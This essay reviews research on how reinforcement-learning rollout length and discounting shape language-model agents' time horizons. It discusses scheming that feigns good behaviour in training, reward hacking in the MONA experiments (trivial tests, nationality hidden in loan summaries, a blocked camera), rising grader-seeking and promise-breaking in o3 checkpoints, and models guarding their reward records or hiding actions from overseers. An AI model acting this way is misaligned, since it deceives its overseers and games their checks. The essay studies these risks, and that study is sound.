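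The effect also depends on what the bonus rewards. In one test, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of similar spread, which the model couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4 per cent but not to zero. The ordinary runs also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which the division could amplify in the same way, and none of them collapsed. Amplifying a small term seems to be most dangerous when the model can keep improving its score on that term without doing the task.

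Excluding groups without a success from the update also prevented the collapse, but the model reached only 39.6 per cent. Fading out the bonus early in training gave 40.1 per cent. Once a model had collapsed, neither removing the bonus nor switching off the division restored its performance within the training time Wang tried.

The bonus also failed on Webshop, where the task reward is a score between 0 and 1 and the rollouts in a group rarely all get the same score. Evidently, prediction bonuses can outweigh differences in task score whenever those differences are small, even if not every rollout fails.

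Most versions were trained only once, with a quarter of the usual training budget, and each evaluation during training used 32 games. The difference between 51.6 and 52.6 per cent is therefore meaningless, but the fall to zero is too large and consistent to be noise. The cause is specific to group-relative training. Wang suggests that such bonuses may be harmless in methods with a critic, but did not test any. When all tasks in a batch share one divisor, a success on any task keeps the divisor from becoming tiny, but the same amplification can occur if every task fails.

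## How far ahead the trained model comes to care

Suppose the bug-fixing agent finds a quick patch that passes today's tests but will break the program in January, when the year changes. Nothing in the agent's reward counts against that patch. Whether the agent avoids it anyway depends on how far ahead the agent looks. People use the word "horizon" for three different things here:

- The *weight of later rewards* is a property of the training objective. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), summarizes it.
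- The *cutoff* is the last moment at which a consequence can still affect the reward. For the bug-fixing agent, this is when the checker runs its tests.
- The *model's horizon of concern* is how late an outcome can occur and still influence what the trained model chooses to do.

The table compares several training set-ups on weight and cutoff (own calculation, ignoring any discount within LaMer's attempts).

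| Training set-up | Weight of a reward at the very end, seen from the first action | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| RL² maze trial, 500 steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.007 | End of the second episode |
| LaMer trial, three attempts, γ_traj = 0.6 | 0.36 | End of the third attempt |
| One rollout of 300 turns, γ = 0.995 per turn | 0.22 | Final check |
| One rollout of 300 turns, no discount | 1 | Final check |

The weight fades before the cutoff in a discounted trial and stays at 1 with an undiscounted terminal reward. In both cases it drops to zero at the cutoff. The failure in January has zero weight in all four set-ups.

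The cutoff can come later than the agent's last action. If the checker runs an overnight test, the result still counts in full. Even a per-turn discount wouldn't reduce it, because the agent takes no turns while the test runs. If a company waited a month for user complaints before scoring each rollout, the cutoff would come a month later, even though the rollouts would be no longer.

### The episode that training incentivizes

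In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether models might behave well during training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the trainer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period from an action to the cutoff, over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences.

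A training run that lasts from January to July can have an incentivized episode of at most six months, because no weight update could have depended on anything that happened after the run ended. The incentivized episode is usually much shorter, but finding its length requires looking at how the updates work.

In RL², the intuitive episode is one attempt at the maze, but the return continues across resets by design, so the incentivized episode is the rest of the trial. Setting the between-episode discount to 0 would shrink the incentivized episode to one attempt. In plain GRPO, both episodes are a single rollout, as long as each rollout starts in a fresh sandbox. If files from one rollout remained in the next, the agent could give up some reward now to make a later task easier, and it would no longer be obvious whether training encourages that.

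The cutoff concerns consequences that actually happen before the update, but a trainer can also reward predicted ones. Suppose a reviewer reads the patch, sees that it will fail in January and deducts points. The deduction arrives before the cutoff, yet it pushes the agent to care about what happens in January. Carlsmith describes a company that rewards a model for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges well enough, the highest-scoring policy may be one that aims at long-term profit. He leaves such predictions out of his definition, but notes that rewarding them could give a model long-term aims even when its incentivized episode is short.

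### When myopic training teaches cooperation with the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a discount factor of 0 really stops training from encouraging investments in the future. In their game, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
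|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, only the present reward should count, so the agent should learn to defect.

A plain policy gradient almost always taught the agent to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer, *population-based training*, in which several agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth at regular intervals. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own updates still used γ = 0. Agents that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection, so more copies of them survived.

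In another version, the second layer was a policy gradient that maximized the sum of rewards over some number of rounds, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. RL² does something close to this on purpose. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because they wanted a short-sighted agent, whereas the designers of a meta-RL system want early episodes to benefit later ones.

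Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed in three of five runs without a second layer, and in those three the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the rewards it records for cooperating include the benefit of that earlier choice, which makes cooperation look as good as defection.

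GRPO avoids this confusion if all siblings start after the same previous move. Suppose two of four siblings defect and two cooperate. After a previous cooperation, defecting earns a reward of 0.5 and cooperating earns 0. After a previous defection, the rewards are −0.5 and −1. In both cases, the advantages after mean subtraction are +0.25 for defecting and −0.25 for cooperating (own calculation), because the previous move shifts every sibling's reward by the same amount and subtracting the mean removes that shift.

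A company may still add a second layer without thinking of it as one, for example by running several training configurations and continuing with the one that scores best. Carlsmith considers such selection generally much weaker than gradient descent. It involves far fewer choices than gradient descent, which can shape a model through millions of weight updates.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits a different agent. This brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most cases, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. For a coding agent, a fresh sandbox is a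 more direct remedy, unless the agent can leave something outside the sandbox.

### An argument for aims that outlast the rollout

The cutoff limits what training rewards, but the trained model might still care about later outcomes. An argument that long, undiscounted rollouts make this more likely, which draws partly on Carlsmith's discussion, goes as follows:

1. Success on long tasks requires planning, and an undiscounted terminal reward gives early preparation full credit.
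2. A model that plans has to represent some outcome that its plans aim at.
3. Several possible aims lead to the same graded behaviour. Some of them extend past the end of the rollout, and training does not penalize them for it.
4. Aims have no time limit unless something adds one, so some models will end up with aims that outlast the rollout.

#### Does a long rollout reward planning?

The reward depends on results, which a model can often achieve through good habits instead of planning. An agent that always reruns the tests after an edit and then addresses the first error may fix many bugs without looking more than one step ahead. Habits probably aren't enough for the hardest tasks, where an agent has to save its turns or set up a diagnostic long before it needs the output.

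How far ahead the trained model comes to care depends more on the length of the tasks than on the lack of a discount. With γ = 0.999, a reward 300 turns away keeps 74 per cent of its weight (own calculation), so a mild discount leaves most of the incentive to plan in place.

#### Does planning require a goal, and which one?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the assumption that a model trained on reward will come to want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. Turner strongly disagrees with the expectation that very capable learned policies will be reward optimizers. His essay covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a class that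 also includes GRPO.

His objection weakens any inference from a model's training objective to its aims. If the form of the reward doesn't determine those aims, then a reward that ends with the rollout also doesn't guarantee that the aims end there.

A model may also have no single goal, and so no single time horizon to measure. Carlsmith doubts that human minds have a slot for a goal and a separate engine for achieving it, as some analyses assume models do. A model might likewise have a tangle of habits and impulses. It could still develop a long-term aim later if it reflected on those impulses and concluded, for example, that it really wanted as many gold coins as possible for all time. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but warns against expecting it. Many people never reflect on their goals so systematically, and those who do often choose short-term goals.

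#### Does training leave later aims alone?

Rewards cannot distinguish between two aims that lead to the same graded behaviour. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn "collect coins for ten minutes" or "collect coins for ever", and it might score equally well with either. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for caring about the next trillion years, yet some people do care about them.

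However, aims confined to the task fit the same data just as well. The missing penalty allows longer aims but doesn't favour them.

Longer aims also tend to show in the model's behavior. Carlsmith imagines a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it wants the problem solved at some point, by anyone, it might spend the time writing a letter urging mathematicians to work on the problem over the next century. Training would penalize the letter because the problem would still be unsolved when the five minutes were up. A trainer can test for such aims by offering the model a few coins now or many coins after the episode ends, and penalizing it for waiting.

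The test is less reliable once the model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins for ever might then take the few coins, because it expects training to change its goal if it waits. It would behave the same as a model that only wants coins now.

#### Are aims unlimited by default?

Carlsmith suggests that a model could learn the goal "solve this problem" with no time limit, and that making it indifferent to what happens after five minutes might take extra work. He adds that a model may not measure time in hours, and might instead learn that it has 100 clicks for a task. Once people use the model, hours or weeks could pass between two clicks, so a limit in clicks need not keep its aims within the calendar time of a training rollout.

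Other goals have a natural end without mentioning time. A model might care that its present answer is honest and be indifferent to what the answer causes. The goal "make these tests pass" is also complete once the tests have passed. Whether training produces an open-ended goal or one that the model can finish probably depends on the tasks and on what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

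Carlsmith also considers a stronger claim, that training might lengthen the time horizon of a model's goals. Suppose a model that understands its situation has a short-term curiosity that sometimes lowers its reward. If its curiosity extended over years, it might cooperate with training now to keep that goal and satisfy it later. It would then earn more reward, so training would favour the longer horizon.

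Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to raise the reward. Curiosity that extends only slightly further into the future may not extend far enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Carlsmith doesn't rule this path out, because intuitions about what small steps can reach have been wrong before, as with the evolution of eyes.

#### Would a discount help?

Two aims that produce the same rollout earn the same discounted return for any γ, so a discount doesn't separate them. Events after the cutoff have zero weight with or without a discount.

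Discounting can discourage an agent from using the rollout to prepare for something later. Suppose the agent fixes a bug but, before finishing, spends 20 extra turns on an arrangement that will be useful after the rollout. Without a discount, the extra turns don't reduce the reward for success, provided the agent has turns to spare. With γ = 0.99 per turn, they reduce it by 18 per cent (own calculation).

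GRPO can make the effect larger. If all eight siblings succeed and only one takes the extra turns, that one has an advantage of 0 without a discount. If the reward is discounted and the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, it becomes −2.65, even when γ is very close to 1 (own calculation, ignoring the small constant in the divisor). But the discount does not penalize an arrangement that takes no extra turns, such as one additional line in a command that the agent needs anyway.

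### Habits that never change the result

Group comparison scores each rollout only by how its reward compares with the rewards of other rollouts on the same task. Suppose the agent sometimes leaves a note in a file that the checker never reads, and the note doesn't affect anything else in the rollout. The note is equally likely to appear in any rollout in the group, and the group's advantages add up to zero, so the note's average advantage is zero. With a critic, the note's average effect on the update is also zero, so neither scheme systematically encourages or discourages the habit. Individual updates still change it by chance, and nothing corrects those changes, so the habit can drift.

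A disposition that only appears after the rollout gets even less feedback. If the agent would behave differently next January, it never writes the tokens that would show this during training, so no update depends on them.

Such dispositions can still change indirectly. The same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so making it more persistent within rollouts might also make it more persistent outside them. Only experiments on trained models can show how a network generalizes in this way, because it can't be derived from the update rule.

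### Shortening the horizon on purpose

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that deliberately trains language models with a short horizon. Their concern was *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two methods credit the action at step i with

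- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. It must be a forecast, like the reviewer's deduction for the failure in January, and not depend on what actually happens next.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing after that. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all states and rewards up to the end of the episode. In their analysis, neither agent has an incentive to control anything after the episode ends.

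GRPO is not myopic in this sense, even though it often treats a whole rollout as one action. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever the environment gives a reward or a response that the model can react to. A rollout with 300 replies from the computer therefore has about 300 steps, and GRPO credits the first of them with the final result.

They ran three experiments:

- *Writing tests.* A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could pass easily. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Each method had ten training runs.
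- *Loan applications.* The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow was right only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality in any of the comparisons over five runs.
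- *A camera and two boxes.* In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw the first box go in. Agents with a long optimization horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Agents with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended.

The grid experiment gives the most direct evidence on horizon length because the researchers varied the horizon gradually. Hacking became more likely as the horizon grew. When they made the approval ratings noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at least one horizon length still gave good results without hacking.

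The source of the approval also mattered. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to pass the nationality on to the frozen copy, even though its updates still covered only one step.

Both language-model experiments had only two steps. In the test-writing experiment, the researchers also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it much. They think this affected learning in subtle ways.

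All three experiments changed what the objective credits within an episode and measured behaviour within an episode. They don't show whether ordinary training produced aims that extend beyond the episode, or whether MONA would prevent such aims. Farquhar and colleagues say that models trained myopically can still act over longer periods, just as models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. MONA can also reduce performance, since a model won't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

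### Does reinforcement learning make models seek the score?

A model that pursues a high score may behave exactly like one that pursues the task itself, as long as the grader rewards doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about its grader.

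The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how a model behaves, so that the model can't imitate behavior it has read about. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code, each in the style the grader prefers in its documents.

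They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

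In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per case.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

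In both early cases, the model broke promises less often after training on the documents than the same checkpoint did before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference in rates between the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that rewarded it for cheating on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

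These results count against a strong reading of Turner's position, in which reinforcement learning never makes a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will earn reward. They don't show that reward is the late checkpoint's main aim in all situations. Most of the tests involved coding, the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the o3 checkpoints come from a single run. The researchers also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader.

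A model that seeks a high score can have a short or a long horizon. It might want only a high score on the present rollout, an aim that ends at the cutoff, or it might want the score so that it can avoid modification and pursue something else afterwards. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so their measure doesn't distinguish between them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several related motives, which differ in how far into the future they extend. A model might want each action to receive strong reinforcement, want a high reward for the episode, or want its developer to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. A model that wants to be deployed would care about what happens after the rollout. A model that wants reward could too, if it cares about the stored reward value. Carlsmith points out that such a model would have a reason to prevent anyone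 from ever editing the record, and warns that trainers who change old rewards might encourage this.

A model that cares only about its score in the current rollout is also less reassuring when rollouts are long. If a rollout lasts a week, the model has a week to plan, and it might hide what it is doing so that nobody stops it before the end. Carlsmith treats episode length and deliberate training on long tasks as separate factors that could affect the chance that a model's aims extend beyond the episode.

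### The missing comparison

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests models' time preferences directly, by adapting experiments in which people choose between an earlier and a later option. It measures how much a model's choices change between prompts that favour the present and prompts that favour the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt favoured the future. The paper also reports that the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation took a future-oriented view when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

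Finished models differ in their text data, size and later training, so comparing them can't show that reinforcement learning caused a preference for the future. A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do 200 turns into a task, when it would have to give something up to get the later outcome.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the discount or the rollout length. Before and after training, each copy would have to choose between a better graded result and a better outcome after the rollout ends. To keep a model from giving the answer it expects the tester to want, the researchers could change its beliefs through documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. No published experiment appears to have compared discounted with undiscounted training, or short with long rollouts, in this way.
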